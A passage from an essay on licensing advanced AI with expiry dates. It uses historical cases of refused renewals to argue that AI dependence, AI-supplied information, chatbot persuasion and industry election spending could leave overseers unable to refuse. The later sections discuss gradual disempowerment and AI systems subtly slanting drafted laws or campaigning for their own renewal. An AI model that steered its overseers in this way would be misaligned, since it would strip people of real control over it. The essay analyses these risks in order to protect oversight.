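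| 1853 | The right to fill civil service posts, and a third of the seats on its board | Its rule in India, with no end date |
| 1858 | Its rule, its territories and its army | Dividends for its shareholders |

#### Why trade went first

Before the 1813 renewal, merchants and manufacturers in Liverpool, Glasgow, Manchester and other cities petitioned Parliament in large numbers to open the East India Company's trade to them. They had ships and goods ready, so Parliament could open the trade without interrupting it. FIBIS's *East India Company Acts of Parliament* records that the 1813 act ended the Company's monopoly in India but kept the one in China, which included the valuable tea trade. Parliament ended the China monopoly 20 years later.

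Parliament's 1833 act also guaranteed shareholders a dividend of 10.5% a year, so they had little reason to fight for a business that was losing money to competitors. The dividend came from taxes on the people of India, who had no say in the settlement.

The Company's rule over India had no such rivals. The 1833 debate was bad-tempered, and James Silk Buckingham, an MP whom the Company had expelled from India for criticizing it in his newspaper, called it "preposterous" to leave an empire to a joint-stock company (Victorian Web). Thomas Macaulay, speaking for the Board of Control, did not really deny that the arrangement was odd, but he argued that the House of Commons had neither the time nor the interest to govern India, and that giving ministers the Company's patronage would let them corrupt British politics. He later took a seat on the governing council in Calcutta at £10,000 a year,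 a post that the same act had created. Macaulay may well have believed his argument, but ambitious politicians could see that they might gain from the Company's continued rule.

The Company's territory kept growing while Parliament removed its commercial privileges. By 1856, the Company or its local allies ruled much of Burma and the whole subcontinent up to the Himalayas, according to UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*. Parliament was taking away the powers that British competitors wanted rather than those that did the most harm.

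#### The rebellion of 1857

In 1857 Indian soldiers in the Company's army rebelled, and the revolt spread across much of northern India. The Company's forces and British troops put it down with great brutality. The following year Parliament transferred the Company's territories, officials and army to the Crown. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, who worked for the Company, drafted its petition against the transfer, but the public blamed the Company for the disaster.

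The decision came five years after Parliament had stopped setting a term, so no expiry date forced it. Two changes had made the decision easier. The Board of Control had held full authority over the Company since 1833, and the directors had lost the power to hand out civil service posts in 1853.

The Crown also did not have to build a new administration, because it took over the existing one. Overseers who cannot stop a service may still be able to replace whoever runs it, if the staff will work for a new employer. The benefit to the people of India was limited, since they went from one unelected foreign government to another. After the transfer, the Company did little more than pay dividends until Parliament dissolved it in 1874.

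### The standing army

An army can remove its overseers by force, which neither Biddle nor the Company's directors in London could do. Oliver Cromwell used English soldiers to clear the House of Commons in April 1653. A generation later, James II built up a large army in peacetime. After he lost the throne, the Bill of Rights of 1689 declared it illegal to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent.

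That spring a regiment at Ipswich mutinied in support of James. Parliament responded with the first Mutiny Act, which let military courts punish mutiny and desertion, with death if necessary. Without it, a soldier who hit his colonel in peacetime had committed only an ordinary assault. The act lasted only about seven months. Parliament soon began renewing it roughly once a year, and also voted the army's pay annually.

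Parliament used these powers in earnest after a war with France ended in 1697. Over the next two years it cut the army in England to 7,000 men and required them all to be native-born subjects, which forced William III to send his Dutch guards home. He was angry enough to draft a speech of abdication. Parliament also let the Mutiny Act lapse in 1698 and did not pass another for more than three years.

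The army continued to exist without the act, although its officers had weaker powers of discipline. It shrank because it lacked money. Members could safely refuse to fund it because the country was at peace, had a strong navy, and could rely on a part-time militia to keep order. Once war with France approached again, they paid for a much larger army.

#### Consent today

Parliament renewed the army's legal basis every year until the 1950s, when it switched to passing an act every five years. The Armed Forces Act 2006, which contains nearly all the rules on command, discipline and military courts, still lapses after a year unless both houses approve an order to continue it. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), these orders can extend the act only to the end of 2026. After that, only a new act can keep it in force. The UK Parliament's *Armed Forces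 Bill* (2026) would again allow yearly extensions, up to the end of 2031.

Nobody expects Parliament to refuse renewal. In the House of Lords debate on the 2025 order, the Conservative peer Lord Lancaster supported the order and also suggested changes to the next act (Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces Act 2006 (Continuation) Order 2025 Debate*, 2025). Renewal now gives legislators a bill that the government has to pass, to which they can attach other demands. On 21 October 2026, about ten weeks before the deadline, the Lords defeated the government by 259 votes to 173 to add a minimum standard for military housing (Forces News' *Armed Forces Bill*).

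The same bill would reduce some of Parliament's control. Ministers would ask Parliament to approve one maximum size for each service, combining regulars and most reservists, instead of more detailed figures. The ministry says this would allow more flexible use of the forces, and it may. But ministers can more easily loosen the conditions of renewal in a renewal bill, because members cannot vote the whole bill down.

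#### The American two-year limit

The US Constitution allows Congress to raise armies but not to appropriate money for them for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the rule in *Federalist* No. 26, arguing that it would oblige legislators to reconsider in public, at least once every two years, whether to keep an army. The whole House of Representatives also faces election every two years, so no House can fund the army far into the next one's term. Navy funding has no such limit, presumably because the framers thought a fleet was less useful for seizing a capital.

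In 1904 government lawyers narrowed the rule by advising that it did not apply to money for guns and equipment. Congress now often funds weapons for three years or more, but it usually votes soldiers' pay annually.

Congress did once let the army's funding run out. In March 1877 House Democrats refused to fund the army unless the law barred it from propping up Republican state governments in the South. The session ended without an agreement, and soldiers went unpaid from July until November. They still served in a war against the Nez Perce people and during a national railway strike. In 1878 Congress attached a restriction to the army's funding bill that still limits the use of soldiers to enforce civilian law.

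The soldiers of 1877 could have ignored Congress, and those dismissed in 1699 could have ignored Parliament. A funding limit can explain only part of why they obeyed. Their obedience also depended on officers who accepted civilian authority and soldiers who expected to be paid eventually.

### Four conditions for refusal

The table separates the Company's trade from its rule in India, because Parliament treated them so differently.

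| | Second Bank, 1832–36 | Company's trade, 1813–33 | Company's rule, to 1857 | English army, 1697–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | State banks, for part of the work | Private merchants | None that Parliament would accept | Navy and militia, in peacetime |
| Rival centre of power | A president with a veto | Merchants and manufacturers | Weak | Parliament against the king |
| Overseers' control of its money | Partial, through government deposits | Little | Little, since it taxed India | Strong, through yearly votes |
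| Ability to act without consent | Could squeeze credit, but needed a charter | Could not keep out rivals without the law | Great, with its own army far away | Great in force, but it needed pay |
| Result | Refused | Refused in stages | Renewed until disaster | Cut sharply |

All three refusals to renew involved a substitute and a strong rival, and the one long failure to refuse involved neither. The two conditions probably support each other, because people who can do the job have a motive to campaign for it and the knowledge to contradict the current holder. The merchants who wanted the Company's trade could also replace it, and state banks had a commercial reason to want the Second Bank gone. Overseers therefore have a reason to keep competitors in business during a licence term, even if one supplier would be cheaper.

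The substitute also has to be adequate, or the refusal to renew may not last. Congress declined to renew the charter of the First Bank of the United States in 1811, then chartered a second bank in 1816.

Control of money mattered most for the army, the only one of the three that could have taken power by force. It mattered less for the Company's trade, which Parliament could end by letting others compete. But a body that raises its own income is harder to refuse when it can also act independently. The Company in India could do both, and Parliament exercised little real control over its conquests. The Bank had plenty of its own money but could not keep its national privileges without the approval of Congress and the president.

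The bank's ability to act without consent did not by itself prevent its overseers from refusing renewal, but it did make refusal more damaging, as the slump of 1833–34 showed. Using such power can also backfire, because it shows the public why the overseers wanted to limit it, and Biddle would have done better to keep lending.

These few cases all come from countries with elected legislatures and a fairly free press, and some are famous because the overseers won. They cannot show how much each condition contributed. Cases from countries where the army took over would support a gloomier conclusion.

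These cases also have a limit that adding more banks, companies and armies would not remove. None of these bodies could think for its overseers, who might be in debt to it or afraid of it but did not need its help to form a judgment. Biddle paid for articles and petitions, and the Company supplied much of what Parliament knew about India. But Jackson could still read the Bank's case and reject it, and Buckingham could tell the Commons what he had seen for himself.

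## How advanced AI could change those who decide on its renewal

An advanced AI system could write the briefing papers a president uses to decide whether to renew its licence, and could draft any veto message. The Second Bank of the United States could pay for articles, but it had no such role in President Jackson's 1832 veto of its recharter. AI companies' money might also have helped the future president win office, and voters might have talked to chatbots every day for years. Even an honest vote held on schedule could then be weak evidence of whether the technology deserved to continue.

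The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A renewal tests a permission only if the overseers can afford to refuse, know enough to judge, and form their judgment independently of whoever holds the permission.
2. As people come to depend on advanced AI, refusal costs more.
3. AI supplies a growing share of the information that overseers use.
4. AI and the companies that sell it change what overseers and voters think, and who becomes an overseer.
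5. These effects grow during the term.
6. So if the renewal comes late enough, overseers may grant it whether or not the technology deserves it.

The more harmful technologies overseers renew, the less a renewal shows that a technology is good. Suppose half the technologies that come up for renewal do more harm than good, and overseers renew 95% of the good ones. If they renew 30% of the harmful ones, a renewal raises the probability that a technology is good from 50% to 76%. If they renew 90% of the harmful ones, the probability rises only to 51%.

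Losing any one of the three conditions can make the test unreliable. A well-informed and independent legislature will still renew a technology that the country cannot do without. In the earlier cost-of-stopping example, growing dependence alone made refusal impractical after about five years. The fifth premise is the easiest to dispute, because people sometimes turn against a technology as it spreads.

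### Collingridge's dilemma

The technology scholar David Collingridge described part of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not yet know what is wrong with it. By the time the faults are plain, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples is the motor car. An early British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

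Collingridge doubted that anyone could become much better at forecasting. He advised societies to prefer technologies whose faults they could find quickly and correct cheaply, which expiry dates and working substitutes are also meant to help them do.

In Collingridge's account, overseers at least learn more about a technology by waiting. With advanced AI they might not, because they could be relying mostly on the AI itself to learn about it. This affects how long the first term should be. In the earlier example of quasi-option value, a review had to catch about 56% of harms before overseers could sensibly rely on a clean result. A longer first term normally increases the share of harms caught, but that share could fall if the overseers' judgment gets worse in the meantime.

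### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without a sudden AI takeover. In its account, economies, cultures and states broadly serve people for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and governments and companies have to keep people reasonably content because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does the work, that need disappears, and votes and purchases lose much of their influence too.

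Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US national output for over a century. A government that taxed AI companies' profits instead of wages would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue. Politicians would still vote, but they might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Human review of those systems might "depend on yet more AI-driven cognition".

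The oil comparison also offers some hope. Norway was an established democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it still is one. Institutions seem more likely to survive a change in the source of a state's money if they are already strong. *Position* (2026), a proposal for a tax on AI, similarly argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens who no longer fund them. Renewal rules should be written equally early, since legislators who no longer need voters will be reluctant to write strict ones.

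Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and historical comparisons, and they have no measurements of the decline they predict. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose power. A successful refusal to renew would interrupt that progress, so anyone who uses the scenario to predict that overseers won't refuse has to explain what stops them.

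Kulveit and colleagues argue that the pressures reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI can spend the profits on influencing policy and public opinion, which brings them more profits. Attempts to fix one problem can also worsen another. For instance, if a government supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, those people become dependent on the government they are supposed to control.

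### How a permission can choose its next overseers

The economists Jinhui Bai and Roger Lagunoff modelled a related problem in *On the Faustian Dynamics of Policy and Political Power* (2011). In their model, whoever holds power chooses a policy that affects who will hold power next. Rulers who choose their preferred policy may hand control to someone with different aims, so they have to compromise on policy to keep control.

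Fear of losing power makes these rulers more cautious. But if a successor will push the same policy further anyway, they have a reason to be bolder, because an early start makes the successor's policy more productive.

Both effects could apply to AI. Suppose overseers expect a permission to bring benefits worth 10 in its first term, but they also see a 50% chance that it will produce successors who keep the technology after it has proved harmful, causing a loss of 30. The permission is then worth 10 − (0.5 × 30), or −5, even though the first term looks good by itself. But if they expect the next government to permit AI whatever they do, refusing gains them little, and they may as well start building the power lines.

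In Bai and Lagunoff's model, power moves between voters whose preferences stay fixed. AI could also change the preferences of people who stay in office, so the model probably understates the problem.

Suppose a panel of nine reviewers needs five votes to refuse renewal, and clear evidence of harm would persuade all nine original members to refuse. If two of them leave during each term and their replacements would never refuse, only three original members remain after three terms, and the panel will renew whatever the evidence.

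| Terms completed | Members who would refuse | Members who never would | Can the panel refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | No |

With three-year terms, the panel can refuse renewal in year six but not in year nine. It cannot use evidence that emerges in year seven, although a majority of its members may have changed without anyone noticing.

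If only one of the two newcomers each term were closed to evidence, the panel could still refuse after four terms. Requiring seven votes to renew would help less, because the permission would fail after three terms, with six votes in favour, but pass after four, with eight. If members left at the same yearly rate, shorter terms would not postpone the date when the panel could no longer refuse, though they would give it more chances to refuse before then. In this example, the drafter gains most by controlling who appoints the replacements.

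### Company money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors are already trying to influence who sits in Congress. Most of the money they spend on this goes through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

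The industry is divided between two networks. Leading the Future, the larger one, wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money is not spent on elections.

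The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and ran for Congress. The figures below come from Sataua.

| Race | Money from AI super PACs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Bores, about $15 million for | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
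| Florida 25th District | $0.86 million for Scott Singer, $0.26 million for Jared Moskowitz | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st District | $0.59 million for Aaron Flint | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | $0.27 million for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

The money won few close races. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, used the donations against Graham by calling her "Data Center Darline". Even Bores's defeat had a limited effect, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

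Some of these losses had little to do with AI. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes their victories only partly to anger over data centres. Most Republican candidates in close races would have done poorly with or without AI money.

The networks also spend money for purposes other than winning close races. Shortly before the election, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, by Sledge's count, and the larger network had mostly backed candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same strategy among cryptocurrency companies, which reward loyal politicians and advertise a high success rate. White argues that much of their influence comes from legislators' fear of them. A member who remembers the $8 million spent attacking Bores might vote for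 renewal without receiving any money, though the election results have probably weakened that fear.

State legislators may be cheaper to influence. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that super PACs funded by Meta were ready to spend $65 million on state candidates who favour AI, and Meta and Google together set up a $10 million committee for California's legislature. Those legislators would matter a great deal if a federal bar on state AI laws expired.

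Lawmakers could make licences conditional on the holder not funding election campaigns. US law already bars companies with federal contracts from contributing to federal campaigns. Extending the ban to licence holders would invite a free-speech challenge, and it would not cover personal donations from executives and investors, which provided much of the money in 2026.

#### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly avoids election money because organizers choose its members by lot. The members hear evidence, question experts and vote on recommendations. In 2016, Ireland convened 99 citizens under a judge to consider several questions, including its constitutional ban on abortion. They recommended removing the ban, and 66% of voters approved its removal in a 2018 referendum.

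For an AI renewal, such an assembly could report shortly before the legislature votes. Its members have no seats to lose, and nobody can buy advertisements against them in advance because nobody knows who they will be. They would still need protection from lobbying once their names were known.

A citizens' assembly gives much less protection if AI has changed the whole public. If only 30% of adults would refuse renewal after hearing the evidence, a random group of 99 almost never contains a majority for refusal. The assembly also depends on whoever prepares its evidence, so it needs independent staff, just as a legislature does.

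### Officials who use AI at work

Congressional staff already use Claude and ChatGPT to draft laws, according to Politico reporting recounted in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026). The lawyers who check drafts for the House of Representatives reportedly spend longer repairing these bills than they would writing them. Their office prepared 30,494 bills in the 2023–24 Congress, nearly three times as many as members introduced. It has since grown to 78 attorneys, but 58% have less than ten years' service.

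The immediate problem is the volume of bad AI-written drafts, though finding mistakes gives lawyers a reason to keep checking. Better drafts will save time, but a tired lawyer who has read hundreds of bills without finding a mistake is less likely to notice a clause that favours the company whose system wrote it. Such a clause could appear without deliberate bias, for example if the system learned from documents written mostly by industry lawyers.

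Legislators may also come to depend on AI in their own campaigns, which would give them a personal reason to renew its authorization. *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* (Larreal, 2026) reports that some Democrats were urging their party in April 2026 to use more AI-made content in its messaging.

Keeping overseers away from AI would not solve the problem. McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices have chatbots but are not allowed to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over AI safety. A senator who has never watched an AI agent carry out a long task has to rely on other people's accounts of it, which companies are willing to supply.

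#### Technical staff for the legislature

O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office that only Congress would control. It would have permanent technical experts, divided into majority and minority staffs with some shared nonpartisan employees, so that each party would have advisers it trusted. Members could try prototype systems in a secure setting, and staff with security clearances could examine classified ones. O'Keefe does not want Congress to depend on the executive's testers, because the executive is asking for approval.

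The office would still rely heavily on tests by outside groups and the executive, so its staff would need to be able to recognize a bad test. They would also need to keep their jobs when political priorities changed. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from the 1970s until it stopped funding the office in 1995. Guaranteeing the new office's funding for longer than the licence term would make it harder for a majority that favours renewal to dismiss the experts just before the decision.

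#### Reviews without the system under review

AI can also help reviewers do better work, for example by searching fault records like those the NRC's early reviewers left unread. A legislature that banned AI from its reviews would lose that help, while the developer would still have it.

A sensible rule would let reviewers use AI but stop them from relying only on the system they are judging. Suppose a developer's logs contain 1,000 incident reports, and an AI system classifies 100 of them as serious. Reviewers then read a random tenth of the reports themselves and find 20 serious ones among those 100. That suggests about 200 serious incidents in total (roughly 120 to 280), so the system has very probably missed some.

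They could also use an older model or a competitor's to read the rest. A competitor's model is less likely to favour the applicant, but it may share the same blind spots, and its maker may want lenient reviews for the whole industry. The human sample is more reliable, as long as people keep the skill to check it. If every analyst has worked with AI for a decade, their judgment may be no better than the system's, much as the Polish doctors found fewer growths after their clinics adopted AI.

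### How far chatbots can change people's minds

Conversations with chatbots can change political opinions, at least in experiments. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults talk to 19 AI models about 707 political issues. On a 0-to-100 scale of agreement with a statement, the conversations moved participants an average of 9.4 points towards the side the model argued for. A version designed to be as persuasive as possible moved them 15.9 points, and moved those who had disagreed at the start 26.1 points. Around two-fifths of the effect remained a month later.

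The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Tailoring the argument to the person added little. The most persuasive versions were also less accurate, and nearly a third of the claims from the version designed for maximum persuasion were wrong.

People are harder to persuade on subjects they know well. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters moved 1.5 points towards Donald Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Most people know less about the terms of an AI licence than about Donald Trump, so the larger figures may be a better guide to how far a chatbot could shift opinion on renewing one.

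A writing assistant can influence people's opinions even when they haven't asked for an argument. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to favour one side. Those people wrote more in favour of that side and also leaned towards it in a later survey of their views. Legislative staff who regularly draft with AI could be influenced in the same way.

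These experiments probably overstate the effect outside the laboratory. The researchers paid participants to read attentively, whereas a voter can close the chat window and a senator also hears from opponents. A change of a few points on a scale also does not translate directly into votes. On the other hand, the experiments mostly tested single conversations, and a person could have thousands over a three-year term.

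AI's ability to persuade can also improve people's judgment. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had an AI model use evidence to argue with about 2,200 Americans against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and stayed lower for at least two months. If a chatbot uses accurate evidence to convince a sceptical voter that AI is safe, that voter has become a better overseer.

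The licence could therefore forbid the holder to train or instruct its systems to favour renewal, while still allowing the systems to discuss it. Before each vote, independent testers could ask the system several hundred questions about its licence, compare the answers with those of rival models and check the factual claims. To test its drafting, they should also ask it to summarise the same hearing many times and count how often it omits each fact. These tests would catch crude campaigning, but a slight slant common to every company's models would be much harder to find, because the testers would have nothing neutral to compare it with.

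### Slow change in what people value

Overseers may also renew a permission because what they want has changed. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this is the most important route to disempowerment, because the values people use to govern the economy and the state come from their culture. On this view, AI that changes the culture will eventually change the laws on AI.

As evidence, *Memetic Capture* cites the influence of social media algorithms on politics, but that influence is disputed. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some of the more than 40,000 Facebook and Instagram users in their study a chronological feed instead of the usual one. After three months, those users' political attitudes had hardly changed. But three months is short compared with a licence term, and the users still lived among people with ordinary feeds.

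Some direct evidence on AI comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that people were adopting distorted beliefs, making value judgments that were not really their own or acting against their values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the signs became more common over time. Users also tended to rate the worrying conversations more highly than others, so a company that trains its models on user approval could make the problem worse.

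*Who's in Charge?* also suggests how rare individual cases could affect a whole society. People who work with AI may outcompete those who work without it. If the work they do with AI reflects their values less faithfully, a growing share of important work will drift away from what people want, even though a person approves each piece.

#### When is a changed mind a problem?

Earlier technologies also changed the people who judged them. Cars led people to move to suburbs, and those people then voted for roads. The contraceptive pill changed what many women expected from work and marriage, and few people would now discount those women's later opinion of the pill because they had used it. Approval after long use often means that a product is good, and people who have lived with AI for six years will know things about it that its first overseers could not.

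This objection is right about most changes of mind. A drafter who treated all later approval as corrupted would let the first generation of overseers rule later ones, which is what Jefferson wanted to prevent. Discounting approval is fair only when there is another reason to distrust it, such as people having no alternative or having learned of the benefits but not the harms. Advanced AI also differs from cars in that it could write the reports used to judge its own safety.

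The comparison schools and hospitals suggested earlier for a limited release would also help separate real benefit from habit, if some of them kept working without the system throughout the term. Overseers could also ask people who had moved between workplaces with and without the system. However, patients and pupils in the comparison group would miss any real benefits.

#### Has wide use made people like AI more?

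So far, opinion in the United States has not softened in the way the argument predicts. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. It was still 50% in 2025, even though the share who had ever used ChatGPT had almost doubled since 2023, from 18% to 34%.

Opposition to AI data centres is even stronger. Seven in ten Americans told Gallup in May 2026 that they opposed one in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost their seats by then had records favourable to AI, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar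 records.

These results are good evidence against the claim that AI has already won over its overseers, but weaker evidence about a future renewal. People can object to a noisy data center that raises their electricity bills while using its services. Voters who dislike AI may also come to depend on it, and a legislature can then decide that refusing renewal would do too much damage, even though most of the public would welcome a refusal. The polls therefore count against the fourth premise much more than against the second.

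#### Criteria fixed in advance

Overseers can protect a later decision from their own changing views by writing down in advance what would count as failure. For example, a licence might end if the rate of serious incidents passed a set level, unless a large majority voted to continue it. Later overseers could still change the standard, but they would have to do so openly and explain why a result that once seemed unacceptable no longer did.

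The criteria should also cover the overseers' own ability to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much it spends without supervision. A licence could add simpler tests:

- Each year, a random sample of hospitals and government offices runs for two days without the system.
- Reviewers check part of the evidence without AI, and publish how often they reach a different conclusion.
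- Every reviewer declares any income from AI companies in the past five years.

If most hospitals failed the two-day test, the legislature would learn, while it still had time to limit the use of AI, that it was losing the power to refuse renewal. The test would be awkward to run and might harm patients if managers prepared badly, so it should start with appointments and records and include intensive care only later.

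Fixed criteria go out of date, and the people who choose them may choose badly. The criteria work best for things anyone can count, such as injuries or hours without service. They cannot settle in advance whether a society should want children to have AI friends, so later overseers will have to decide questions like that themselves.

### Building capacity early

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should spend heavily now on the ability to regulate advanced AI later. It favors avoiding strict rules while nobody knows what the technology will do. But hiring experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible laws take years, so a government that waits for unmistakable danger will probably be too late.

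Their proposals include reports from developers, audits, whistleblower protections, government testing and a reserve corps of private-sector experts who could advise in an emergency. The main cost they see is public money, and they think almost any amount would be worth spending if AI may bring changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They think even Britain spends far too little, though it gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of the American equivalent.

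They also favour "if-then" rules, which legislators write in advance but which take effect only when a stated event occurs. For AI renewals, these would let cautious overseers decide before dependence and persuasion could influence them. Like the computing thresholds in the federal bills, a trigger can go out of date. California's vetoed AI safety bill of 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, which is quicker, but AI companies would then have to lobby only one small office instead of a whole legislature.

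The usual objection to giving officials new powers is that they will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that testing and reporting are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. Their answer is reasonable for powers to gather information, but it assumes that the politicians remain independent.

A more serious problem is that staff and information protect only one of the three conditions for a real renewal. Even if an excellent testing agency tells legislators that a system is dangerous, hospitals may be unable to work without it. The strategy keeps regulatory options open while the technology spreads, but that spread can remove the option of stopping. A country that follows Winter and Bullock's advice should therefore also limit dependence, although they would probably consider some of those limits premature.

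In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Winter and Bullock opposed the proposal because Congress would have removed the states' rules without passing any of its own. The states also provide a second set of overseers, with different voters and officials, and some might still be willing to refuse renewal if Congress no longer was.

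The testing staff, the comparison hospitals and the criteria should be in place before the first licence begins, because the people who would set them up later may no longer see the need. Overseers are most able to refuse renewal the first time, which is a reason to keep the first term short.
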